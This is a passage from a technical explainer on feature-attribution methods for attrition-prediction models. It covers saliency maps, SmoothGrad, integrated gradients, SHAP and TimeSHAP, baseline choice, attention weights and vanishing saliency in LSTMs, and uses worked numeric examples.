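Smilkov and colleagues also observed that a few pixels often have far steeper slopes than the rest, which makes almost everything else in the picture look black. They recommend capping the values at the 99th percentile. A log of seven behaviours over 30 days has 210 cells, so the cap would affect only the top two or three. A retention team would look at those cells first, and after capping they may have the same colour even if one slope is ten times another.

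### Flat regions

If the small model counts only the first visit to the cancellation page, its logit becomes z = 1 − 0.5a + 2 · min(v, 1). A user with no active days and three visits has a logit of 3. A small change in the number of visits has no effect, so the slope for visits is zero and the cell is black. But with no visits, the logit would be 1 and the probability would fall from 0.95 to 0.73.

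This is called saturation, where an input has a large effect overall but a slope near zero at the user's actual values. Saturation can make an overall map show the opposite of what a reader would expect. In the changed model, the slope for visits is 2 for everyone who has never opened the cancellation page and 0 for everyone who has opened it twice or more. If most users have never opened the page, their slopes will make it bright on the overall map.

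The probability itself flattens near 0 and 1, where p(1 − p) approaches zero. Taking the slope of the logit removes this flatness but not flatness inside the network. An LSTM controls its memory with functions that level off for large positive and negative values, and it can learn the equivalent of min(v, 1) from data. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore note that saliency fails the basic requirement that an attribution method give a nonzero score to any input that changes the prediction. Integrated gradients, which Kwon and colleagues used for the health app, address this problem.

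### Averaging over noisy copies

Slopes can also change sharply between nearly identical inputs. Smilkov and colleagues made changes to a photograph that were too small for a person to notice and tracked the slopes for a single pixel. The slopes varied a great deal, although the network classified every version correctly. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network consists of many linear pieces, and the slope can jump wherever two pieces meet.

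SmoothGrad, the method they proposed, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 random photographs and found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients. Coherence is weak evidence that the smoothed maps are more accurate, because the researchers had no correct answer to compare them with, and a network may depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge both points and offer their explanation as a conjecture.

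Sarpong and Commey show that averaging the signed slopes gives exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the average of the original model's outputs around x. Averaging absolute slopes instead does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that SmoothGrad adds a series of higher-order derivatives to the gradient rather than smoothing it. The two descriptions are compatible for signed slopes of a smooth function, because an average of nearby slopes equals the slope at the centre plus terms that depend on how the function bends. The series is less helpful for a ReLU network, because the network's higher derivatives are zero wherever they exist, yet noise still changes its average slope.

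The noise level, σ, sets the size of the neighbourhood the map describes. For the user with three visits in the saturated model, when σ is one visit, about 2% of the noisy copies have fewer than one visit, and the average slope rises from 0 to 0.05. When σ is two visits, the share is 16% and the slope is 0.32. Neither slope is the correct one, so a smoothed map is hard to interpret unless its maker reports σ.

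Adding noise also works less well for logs than for photographs. On a day without activity, about half the noisy copies have negative activity, which the model never saw in training. If the heaviest listener in the data left the music on for 24 hours, noise set at 10% of the range would be 2.4 hours, which would swamp the record of someone who listens for half an hour a day. An analyst could choose a separate noise level for each column, or replace parts of the log with those of similar users, but replacing parts of the log no longer produces the gradient of a model smoothed with normally distributed noise.

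### When the inputs are events

Some models read a list of events instead of a table of counts, and an event either happened or did not. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, life2vec, trained on Danish work and health records from 2008 to 2015. Its predictions include whether a person will die within four years. Each record becomes a few tokens from a fixed vocabulary, such as a type of job, a diagnosis or one of 100 income bands. A company could encode clicks and purchases in the same way.

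The token for sick leave can't be increased slightly, but the model converts each token into a list of numbers that can vary continuously. This list, called an embedding, has 280 numbers and is learned in training, so the gradient for one token is a list of 280 slopes. Savcisens and colleagues reduced the slopes to a single score by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, then averaged the score over noisy copies of the input, following SmoothGrad.

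The gradient's length is the rate at which the output changes when the event's embedding moves in the steepest direction. Usually no real event lies in that direction. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, with slopes of 0.3 and −0.4, so the length is 0.5. Replacing the event with another whose embedding differs by 0.4 and 0.3 changes the output by 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, to a first approximation, even though the token is bright on the heat map.

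Other ways of reducing the list to a single number can produce a different ranking. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists three in use for text classifiers: the length, the sum of absolute values, and the plain mean. A second token with slopes of 0.5 and 0.1 would rank below the token above by the sum of absolute values (0.6 to 0.7), just ahead of it by length (0.51 to 0.50), and far ahead by the mean (0.30 to −0.05). Bastings and colleagues planted artificial clues in texts so that they knew which words their models relied on. They found that details such as this choice can significantly affect whether a method finds the clues.

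Savcisens and colleagues give one example, part of the record of a person who survived and had a predicted probability of early death of 0.23. They colour tokens green for a positive contribution and red for a negative one, and interpret an outpatient visit as lowering the probability and sick leave as raising it. The score they define is a length, which is never negative, so it cannot provide those signs. They may have plotted a signed score, but they do not describe one.

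They are more cautious about conclusions for the whole population, for which they call saliency unreliable and used a method called TCAV instead. The model condenses each life into a summary vector. The researchers trained simple classifiers to separate the summaries of people who share an attribute, such as a certain diagnosis, from those of other people. Each classifier gives a direction in the space of summaries. They then measured how the output changes as a summary moves in that direction, and compared the result with random directions. A managerial job or a high income moved the prediction towards survival, and a mental-health diagnosis moved it towards death. TCAV still measures sensitivity, but its direction corresponds to a known attribute and its result has a sign.

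Event lists have a further drawback for predicting attrition. A user's inactivity may be the best sign that they are leaving, but an event list has no token for it, so the heat map has no cell to highlight. The inactivity can be represented only through the time stamps of the events around it. A table of counts, by contrast, records a day without activity as a zero in a cell that the heat map can highlight.

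### Changing the logits without changing the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raised a more basic objection to gradients of logits. Many classifiers have one logit for each outcome and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function. With two outcomes,

p(leave) = e^(z_leave) / (e^(z_leave) + e^(z_stay)).

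Adding the same function g(x) to both logits multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by e^(g(x)), which cancels, so every user's probabilities and the training loss stay the same. But the gradient of z_leave changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

In the small model, z_leave = 1 − 0.5a + 2v and z_stay = 0. Adding 3a to both changes the slope of z_leave for active days from −0.5 to +2.5, so activity wrongly appears to make leaving more likely. Adding ten times the number of profile-picture changes to both would make that column the brightest on the map, even though it has no effect on the model's predictions.

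*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on a well-known image classifier. After the alteration, heat maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, more or less regardless of the class, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

In ordinary networks, which haven't been deliberately altered in this way, the gradients of logits look orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this is because each logit partly reflects how common an input is within its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the input more typical of that class. To test this, they trained an image classifier with an added term that brings the frequencies implied by its logits closer to those of the real data. The gradients became more structured and informative, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing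 the frequencies away from the data had the opposite effect on the gradients. If the same holds for activity logs, a map of z_leave could highlight habits that are typical of leavers but equally typical of everyone else.

Srinivas and Fleuret's argument applies to attrition models with two outputs and a softmax when one logit is explained alone. The remedy is to explain an output that corresponds to the question. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) explains a two-class prediction through the difference between the logits, z_leave − z_stay, in which g cancels. The argument does not affect an attrition model with a single output and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), because its z is already the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and adding anything to z would change the prediction.

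In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally prefer the probability because training compares the probabilities, not the logits, with the true labels. They make an exception for methods that work poorly when gradients vanish, such as plain saliency, and suggest the logarithm of the probability as a third option. The table gives the slope for active days under each choice, with z_stay = 0 before any function is added.

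| Output | User with p = 0.5 | User with p = 0.999 | Same after adding g to both logits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| z_leave alone | −0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| z_leave − z_stay | −0.5 | −0.5 | yes |
| Probability of leaving | −0.125 | −0.00046 | yes |
| Logarithm of that probability | −0.25 | −0.00046 | yes |

An experiment with images confirms that following the gradients of these outputs has different effects. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a test on nine image classifiers, nudging the pixels step by step along a gradient. Following the gradient of the correct class's logit raised that logit, while following a contrastive gradient, equivalent to that of the probability, raised the probability and the accuracy. A logit can rise without making its class more likely, because the rival logits may rise as well.

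For an overall map of attrition, the difference between the logits is usually the better choice because it does not shrink the slopes of users with confident predictions. The slope of the probability suits a single user when a team wants to know how many percentage points a small change in the log would move the prediction. If that slope is almost zero for a user at 0.999, the map correctly shows that no small change would move the prediction much.

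## Contribution: dividing one prediction among events and features

A contribution is the part of a prediction that one recorded value accounts for, compared with a reference input called the baseline. Contributions cover the whole difference between a user's log and the baseline, whereas sensitivity measures the effect of small changes to the log. For a user with a predicted probability of 0.999, the slopes of the probability are all close to zero, but a map of contributions is supposed to show what in the log must have pushed the prediction that high.

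In the small invented model, z = 1 − 0.5a + 2v, visits to the cancellation page contribute to a prediction only if the user's number of visits differs from the baseline's. The contribution therefore depends on the baseline, which the analyst has to choose.

### Four ways to compute a contribution

The simplest method, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the value in the cell:

c_i = x_i · ∂z/∂x_i.

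Gradient times input scores each feature by multiplying its value by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that feature. In a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value. In other models, the method fails under saturation, where increasing a feature further no longer changes the prediction. For example, in the version of the small model that counts only the first visit, a user's three visits score 3 × 0 = 0, even though the first visit affected the prediction.

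Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method collects slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the user's log x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ [∂z/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα.

In practice, the analyst creates a series of logs that change from the baseline to the user's log in equal steps and computes the slopes at each one. A cell's score is its average slope times the difference between the user's value and the baseline value.

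Suppose a user has no active days and three visits, and the baseline is the typical user, with four active days and no visits. The slope for visits is 2 over the first third of the line from the baseline to this user, where the number of visits is below one, and 0 after that. The average slope is 2/3, so the three visits contribute 3 × 2/3 = 2. Inactivity contributes −0.5 × (0 − 4) = 2. The two contributions add up to 4, the difference between this user's logit of 3 and the typical user's −1.

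This property, called completeness, lets analysts check their arithmetic. In this example, the visits appear to contribute 1.5 with four steps and 1.8 with 20 steps, so the total falls short of 4. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM-based translation system.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces one cell with the baseline's value, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

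c_i = z(x) − z(x with x_i replaced by x′_i).

The scores don't always add up to the effect of removing the cells together, though. Suppose a user opened the cancellation page once in each of the last two weeks and the model counts only the first visit. Removing either visit changes nothing because the other remains, so both cells score zero. Removing both lowers the logit by 2.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with such overlaps by considering every order in which the inputs could change. Starting from the baseline, the method switches the inputs to the user's values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over all orders. Whichever of the two visits comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1. The general formula is

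φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

M is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that exclude i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the user's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the prediction minus a baseline, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input has at least as much effect as before.

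Computing the formula exactly is rarely possible because there are too many sets of cells. A log of seven behaviours over 30 days has 210 cells and more than 10^63 sets. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of these sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The regression's coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

Two methods can both add up correctly and still divide a prediction differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the entire output to the input with the value 1, because that input stays the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. The Shapley values are one half each, because neither input has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring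 one answer "somewhat subjective".

Integrated gradients was introduced with a mathematical argument that the straight line is the natural path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four sets of requirements that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. These results do not show whether a retention team has any reason to insist on those requirements.

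### What a zero baseline does to silence

User A has no active days and one visit to the cancellation page, which gives a logit of 3. The table divides this prediction using three baseline users, none of whom has visited the page.

| Baseline | Baseline's logit | Contribution of inactivity | Contribution of the visit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero log | 1 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Typical user, 4 active days | −1 | +2 | +2 | 4 |
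| Daily user, 7 active days | −2.5 | +3.5 | +2 | 5.5 |

Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give these numbers because the model is linear. Gradient times input always gives the first row. Depending on the baseline, inactivity is irrelevant, as important as the visit, or the main reason for the prediction. All three rows are correct, but they compare User A with different people.

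The methods agree less on the probability scale. User A's probability exceeds the typical user's by 0.68, which integrated gradients and Shapley values split into 0.34 for each input. Occlusion gives only 0.22 for each, because when one input is reset, the other keeps the probability high.

The all-zero row matters most in practice because zero is the usual baseline. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) describe it in *TIMING* as the typical baseline for time series. Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* for all the gradient and masking methods they compared on models of video viewing and film ratings. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the cell's value by an average slope, so a cell that contains 0 scores 0 regardless of how the model uses it.

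In an activity log, a day without activity is a row of zeros. If a subscriber listened to music every day until two weeks ago and then stopped, the last two weeks may be the whole reason for a high predicted risk. But with a zero baseline, those weeks are black on the map because they match the baseline. The only bright cells are the earlier days of listening, which probably have negative scores because listening lowers the risk. If the map shows absolute values, a reader could easily conclude that listening raised the predicted risk.

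Checking completeness does not reveal the problem, because the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual log and its output for the all-zero log, and the output for the all-zero log already includes the effect of inactivity.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal and produces a prediction near zero. A black image meets both conditions for a network that recognises objects. For attrition the conditions tend to conflict, because an all-zero log contains no events but is strong evidence that the user has left. Even the small model gives such a log a 0.73 probability of attrition.

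The meaning of zero also depends on how the analyst prepared the data. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* tests attributions on its two equivalent handwritten-digit networks, whose input pixel values differ only by a constant shift. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline produced different maps for the two networks.

For example, if the analyst records activity in the small model as the difference from four days, a′ = a − 4, the model becomes z = −1 − 0.5a′ + 2v and makes the same predictions as before. User A now has a′ = −4, so with a zero baseline inactivity contributes +2 instead of 0. Standardising the columns, a common step before training, likewise moves zero to the average user. Two teams with equivalent models could therefore both report a "zero baseline" and disagree about whether inactivity affected the prediction.

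In the digit experiment, integrated gradients gave consistent maps when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value moved with the shift. For an activity log, the lowest value is a silent day, so this baseline would give consistent maps but would still assign no importance to silent days. In the digit experiment, it also failed to give consistent maps when the researchers shifted the pixels by different amounts, in a checkered pattern. It is safer to define the baseline as a user in the original units and then put that user's log through the same preparation as everyone else's.

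Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent inputs, φ_j = w_j · (x_j − E[x_j]), compares each input with its average. If users average four active days and 0.05 visits, User A's inactivity contributes +2 and the visit +1.9. But nobody visits a page 0.05 times, and an average log can show the same moderate activity every day, with none of the gaps in real logs. As an alternative, Sarpong and Commey list using real examples from the data and averaging the scores over many of them. A team that wants to know why the model ranks a user above those who stayed could compare that user with a sample of users who stayed. To find out what has changed, it could use the same user's log from three months earlier.

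### TimeSHAP and the older bank clients

Standard SHAP software scores the inputs of a single event. When a network processes events in sequence, the software changes only the latest event and leaves the network's memory of earlier events unchanged. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, extended KernelSHAP to whole sequences. They tested it at the fraud-detection company Feedzai on a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, that uses a bank client's logins, transactions and changes to account settings to estimate whether a thief has taken over the account.

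TimeSHAP begins by grouping old events, since distant events often matter little. It splits the sequence just before the latest event and treats each part as one input. The Shapley value of the older part then needs only four runs of the model:

φ_old = ½ [f(old, recent) − f(base, recent)] + ½ [f(old, base) − f(base, base)].

Here "base" means that TimeSHAP has replaced every event in that part with an average event from the training data. TimeSHAP moves the split back one event at a time until the absolute value of φ_old falls below a threshold (0.025 in the study). It then treats everything before the split as a single event.

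It then scores the remaining events by running the model on up to 32,000 sampled versions of the sequence, each with a different selection of events replaced by the average event. It converts the model's outputs into scores with KernelSHAP's regression. To score the features, it repeats the procedure but replaces a feature, such as the amount of money, throughout the sequence.

Scoring every cell separately would take far too many runs. TimeSHAP gives a cell its own score only if its event and its feature are both important, meaning that each scored above 0.1 in absolute value. It puts the remaining cells into one group for each important event, one for each important feature, one for the old events, and one for everything else. In the paper's example, a grid of 60 events and 10 features has two important events and three important features, so its 600 cells become 13 groups, six of which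 are single cells.

This saves a great deal of computing, but grouping old events can hide strong contributions. The threshold applies to the total for those events, so a strong positive contribution and a strong negative one could cancel each other out.

Bento and colleagues tried the grouping on 1,000 sequences that the model had flagged as fraud. The median length fell from 138.5 events to 14. The mean fell proportionally less, from 182 to 33, and the longest sequence still had 1,130 events. Grouping also made the scores more stable, though they were still very noisy. Over ten runs, their standard deviation fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times the mean.

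On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score, so the earlier events together accounted for more than half. In one sequence with a score of 0.84, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001. The largest contribution, 0.48, came from a change to the account settings four events earlier. A login and a transaction followed the change, a pattern fraud analysts know well from stolen accounts.

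The client's age had the third-highest average contribution of any feature (0.090), after the type of transaction (0.29) and the type of event (0.092). This raised the suspicion that the model discriminated by age. A later audit found a higher rate of false positives among older clients, meaning the model flagged honest older people more often than honest younger ones.

Here, a map led the researchers to a specific suspicion, which they checked against real outcomes. The evidence of unequal treatment comes from that audit, since a high score for age doesn't establish it. A model can use age and still make mistakes equally often about old and young clients, or ignore age and treat them differently because of features that correlate with it. Bento and colleagues don't report how large the difference was. They also report no audits of low-scoring characteristics, so it is hard to say how reliably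 a high score indicates this kind of problem.

Bento and colleagues' results include an example of the baseline hiding an input. Two features scored zero in every sequence, and each had the same value throughout the raw data. A constant feature equals its average, so replacing it with that average changes nothing. They acknowledge that their choice of baseline might explain such zeros. For a daily activity log, though, the average baseline has an advantage over zero, because a day with no activity differs from an average day and can therefore receive a nonzero score.

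### Logs that no user could produce

All these methods except gradient times input run the model on artificial logs. For example, setting the listening time in a KKBox log to zero without changing the number of songs can produce a subscriber who played 40 songs in zero seconds. The training data contains no such logs, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary.

Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that such combinations could distort Shapley values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the distortion is hard to detect because, when removing a feature changes a prediction, the cause may be the lost information or the noise that the removal introduced. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of methods that mask parts of a time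 series.

Integrated gradients has the same problem. With a zero baseline, it runs the model on scaled-down copies of the user's log, which can contain half a visit or a fifth of a login. Jang and colleagues add that scaling every day by the same factor preserves the proportions between days, so the method never measures how the model responds when a pattern over time breaks down.

One remedy is to fill the gaps with values that fit the rest of the log. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, averaging over the values that occur together with the known ones. But those averages are hard to estimate, so practical versions usually draw the missing values as if the inputs were independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree in general only when the inputs are independent.

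Independent draws and draws that respect the link between the columns can give very different contributions. Suppose that every song lasts four minutes and that a model uses only the minutes: z = −0.01 × minutes. The average user plays 25 songs, or 100 minutes, and the user in question plays none. With independent draws, the minutes contribute +1 and the songs 0. If the draws respect the link, each column contributes +0.5, because zero songs already implies zero minutes. This second calculation never uses an impossible log, but it gives half the credit to a column that the model doesn't use. Independent draws are therefore better for finding out which columns the model uses, even though they can create impossible logs.

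Occlusion can replace a value with one copied from a random user or one from a generative model trained to produce plausible data. A copied value is realistic by itself but may not fit the cells around it. A generative model can produce a value that fits better, but errors in that model then affect the map.

Jang and colleagues' method, TIMING, keeps random stretches of the real log in place, applies integrated gradients to the rest, and averages the results over many such choices. The altered logs stay closer to the original, but the scores no longer add up to the difference from the baseline. The researchers compared the methods on hospital records by deleting the highest-scoring points one after another and adding up the changes in the prediction. TIMING reached 0.366 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.342. When they replaced the deleted points with averages instead of zeros, the figures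 were 0.177 and 0.172. The improvement is therefore small and depends on the replacement. TIMING still multiplies by the value in the cell, so days without activity stay black.

Pandey and colleagues train a second copy of the model on sequences in which each interaction has a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros, so that masked data resembles what the copy was trained on. They use this copy to test attributions computed from the original. The test therefore measures how masking changes the copy's output, which may differ from how it changes the original's. Zeros would also be a poor mask for a daily activity log, because a hidden day would look the same as a day with no activity. Hidden days would need their own marker, like the special value that Nigam and colleagues use for days before a user signed up.

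### Attention weights

Several attrition studies have used attention weights in place of attributions. In *IAN*, for example, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) predicted attrition on Yelp and Foursquare with an attention network and wrote that its attention output shows which features dominate the predictions.

Attention weights are positive and add up to one for every user, so they do not show whether an event raised or lowered the prediction, and they do not sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. For example, a model's logit might be the weighted average of two days' values, where Monday has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and Tuesday has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. Monday adds 0.09 to the logit and Tuesday adds 0.5, but Monday is nine times as bright on an attention map.

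Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the ranking by gradient in LSTM-based models of text. They used a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across seven classification datasets, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47. In simpler models that process each word separately, it was between 0.65 and 0.81, which suggests that the low correlations arise largely because the LSTM mixes information between words.

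Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that gave the same prediction. In one film review, the model's attention was on the word "waste". When they moved it to "was", the prediction stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the result, so the original map was misleading.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters a model uses to compute them. Those parameters are learned together with the rest of the model. The existence of another set of weights shows only that attention is not the sole possible explanation.

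Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed tests of when attention is informative. In one, they retrained the models with equal weights for all words. The F1 score hardly changed on a set of news articles (0.964 to 0.960), so attention could not explain much there, but it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital notes about diabetes. In another test, they gave the learned weights to a simple model that reads each word without its context. On the diabetes notes, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, and 0.404 with equal weights, so the learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

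The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Wiegreffe and Pinter found the evidence of weak correlation convincing. Attention weights can show which words tend to be useful but still be a poor guide to what determined one prediction. A team that models attrition could repeat the equal-weights test by retraining its model once with all attention weights equal. If the AUC stays the same, the learned weights add little to the model's performance, so a map of them can explain little.

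Later work has mostly moved away from using the raw weights alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives formulas for the different explanations of one attention model and concludes that methods based on gradients or altered inputs provide more insight than the weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a shift towards changing parts of the attention mechanism and observing the effect. However, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) says the value of attention weights as evidence is still contested, and notes that most of the original experiments used text classifiers, not the language models common today.

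Other methods combine attention weights with gradients. Grad-SAM, described in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, setting negative gradients to zero. A weight therefore counts only if increasing it would raise the output.

Pandey and colleagues compared the two approaches on models that predict whether someone will watch a short video for at least 18 seconds. They ranked each user's past interactions by importance score, masked them in groups, and correlated the scores with the predicted probability after masking. A good method should produce a correlation close to −1, because masking the most important interactions should lower the probability most. In a plain transformer with 100 past interactions, raw attention traced through the layers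 had a correlation of +0.930, so masking the interactions with the most attention tended to leave the probability highest. Grad-SAM had a correlation of −0.825 on the same model, and integrated gradients had one of −0.972 on a convolutional network.

Raw attention did better for the plain transformer on film ratings, where it reached −0.951. Grad-SAM weakened to −0.308 on the video data when the history grew to 1,000 interactions. Pandey and colleagues think this happens because attention weights tend to become nearly equal in long sequences. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-SAM stayed below −0.9 at the same length in two other transformers that compute their weights in the same basic way.

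## Importance over time: why maps of sequence models favour recent days

Heat maps for attrition models tend to get brighter towards the end of the log. Kwon and colleagues' importance scores for the health app grew over the last days, and the periodic peaks in Tan and colleagues' maps rose towards the target window. TimeSHAP could merge most of a bank client's older events into one because their combined contribution was small.

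This pattern may well come from users' behaviour, since people who are about to leave often stop using the service first, which makes last week a better guide to next month than last spring. But a model can also depend on recent days because of how it stores the past, even if earlier days contain useful information. Or the model may use the early days, but the scoring method gives them low scores. The map looks the same in all three cases, and only the first would justify telling a retention team that early behaviour has little predictive value.

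### How an early day fades in an LSTM

An LSTM updates its memory, c, once per time step:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · c̃_t

Here c̃_t is the new information from day t, the input gate i_t sets how much of it to add, and the forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory to keep. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. The model computes its logit z from the memory after the last day, T.

The saliency of an early day t is the slope of z with respect to that day's inputs, x_t. The early day can affect the final memory by several routes, because the gates also depend on the previous day's output. Those routes pass through weight matrices, and their effect dies away over many steps if the weights are small enough. On the direct route, each later day multiplies the old memory by its forget gate:

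∂z/∂x_t ≈ ∂z/∂c_T · (f_T · f_(T−1) · … · f_(t+1)) · ∂c_t/∂x_t.

If every forget gate is 0.9, the product in brackets is 0.042 after 30 steps and 0.00008 after 90. A visit to the cancellation page 90 days ago would be about 13,000 times dimmer than the same visit on the last day. If every gate is 0.99, the product after 90 steps is 0.40. The LSTM learns its gate values from data, and they can differ between days and between the numbers in its memory, so the fading may be severe or slight.

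Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) named this effect vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their formula exaggerates the decay because it also multiplies by an output-gate term at every step, while on the direct route that term applies only once, on the last day.

How much an early input fades on the map depends on the number of steps the model processes after it, rather than the number of days. Tan and colleagues' LSTM processes 24 monthly snapshots of KKBox data, so if its forget gates were all 0.9, the first snapshot would keep about 9% of its brightness. The rising peaks in their maps could therefore come from the forget gates or from the subscribers' behaviour.

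A tiny slope for day 1 can accurately measure the model's sensitivity to day 1. The map misleads readers who take it to show how much the model relies on that day, or how informative that day is about users.

### Signals hidden in noise

Ismail and colleagues tested saliency maps on artificial data in which they knew which inputs identified the class. Each example was a table of 100 features over 100 time steps, filled with random noise. In one block of cells, they added 1 to every value for the first class and subtracted 1 for the second. Nothing outside the block helped identify the class.

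The experiment compared an ordinary LSTM with one that had input-cell attention. At each step, the modified LSTM receives weighted averages of all the inputs so far instead of only the current input, which gives early inputs a short path to the output. The overlap score in the table is the weighted Jaccard similarity, where higher is better.

| Steps with the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: overlap |
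|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The middle row is the best evidence against the maps, because an LSTM with 98.6% accuracy must have used the signal, yet its map did not show this. The first row is much weaker evidence. An accuracy of 53.4% is barely better than guessing, so that LSTM had hardly learned to use the early signal, and a map that left the early steps blank may have been correct. A variant in the paper's supplement, which takes the maximum of the LSTM's outputs over all steps, provides stronger evidence for the early signal. It reached 99.9% accuracy, but its overlap was only 0.002.

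The overlap scores are harder to interpret than they look. The published formula is

J = Σ min(|x_i|, R_i) / Σ max(|x_i|, R_i),

where R_i is the saliency of cell i and |x_i| is the absolute value of the input, including the noise. Suppose the signal covers 40% of the cells. A perfect map, with 1 in every signal cell and 0 elsewhere, would then score only about 0.29. The formula also penalises a map whose slopes are all small, even if the largest are in the right place. A second measure in the paper does compare the map with the true signal cells. On that measure lower is better, and an entirely blank map would score 1. With the signal in the middle, the LSTM scored 1.003 and the modified version 0.891. Both measures therefore favour input-cell attention, but neither score means that a map found some percentage of the signal.

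A model can rely on a signal that its map barely shows, because many small slopes can add up. Suppose 1,000 signal cells each have a slope of 0.01, and 100 noise cells at the end each have a slope of 0.3. The signal moves all 1,000 cells together by 1, which changes the logit by 10. The noise partly cancels out and typically changes the logit by about 3. The signal therefore determines almost every prediction, although each signal cell is 30 times dimmer than each noise cell. A long, slow decline in listening could disappear from a map of attrition in the same way. Summing signed contributions over whole months would make it easier to see.

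Ismail and colleagues found a similar problem in maps of models trained on brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Models trained only on the rest period identified the task no better than chance, so that period held no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the cells in the top tenth of the ordinary LSTM's map came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the cells that the modified LSTM's map ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The ordinary LSTM evidently depended more on those cells than on the ones its own map highlighted, which suggests that the mapping method failed.

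Input-cell attention gives better maps by changing the model, so its maps can't explain an LSTM that a company already uses. The change can also reduce accuracy. When the position of the signal varied between examples, the modified LSTM reached 77.6% accuracy, whereas an LSTM with attention applied to its outputs reached 100%.

Another repair changes the training. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) repeatedly put random values in place of the inputs that had the smallest gradients, and penalised the model if its output changed. An LSTM's maps had been more accurate the later the signal appeared, but after this training their accuracy no longer depended on the signal's position. Removing the bias towards late steps was evidently not enough to make the maps good, however. On a broader set of ten artificial datasets,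 the precision of the LSTM's gradient maps was 0.119 below that of a random ranking with the new training, compared with 0.113 below with ordinary training.

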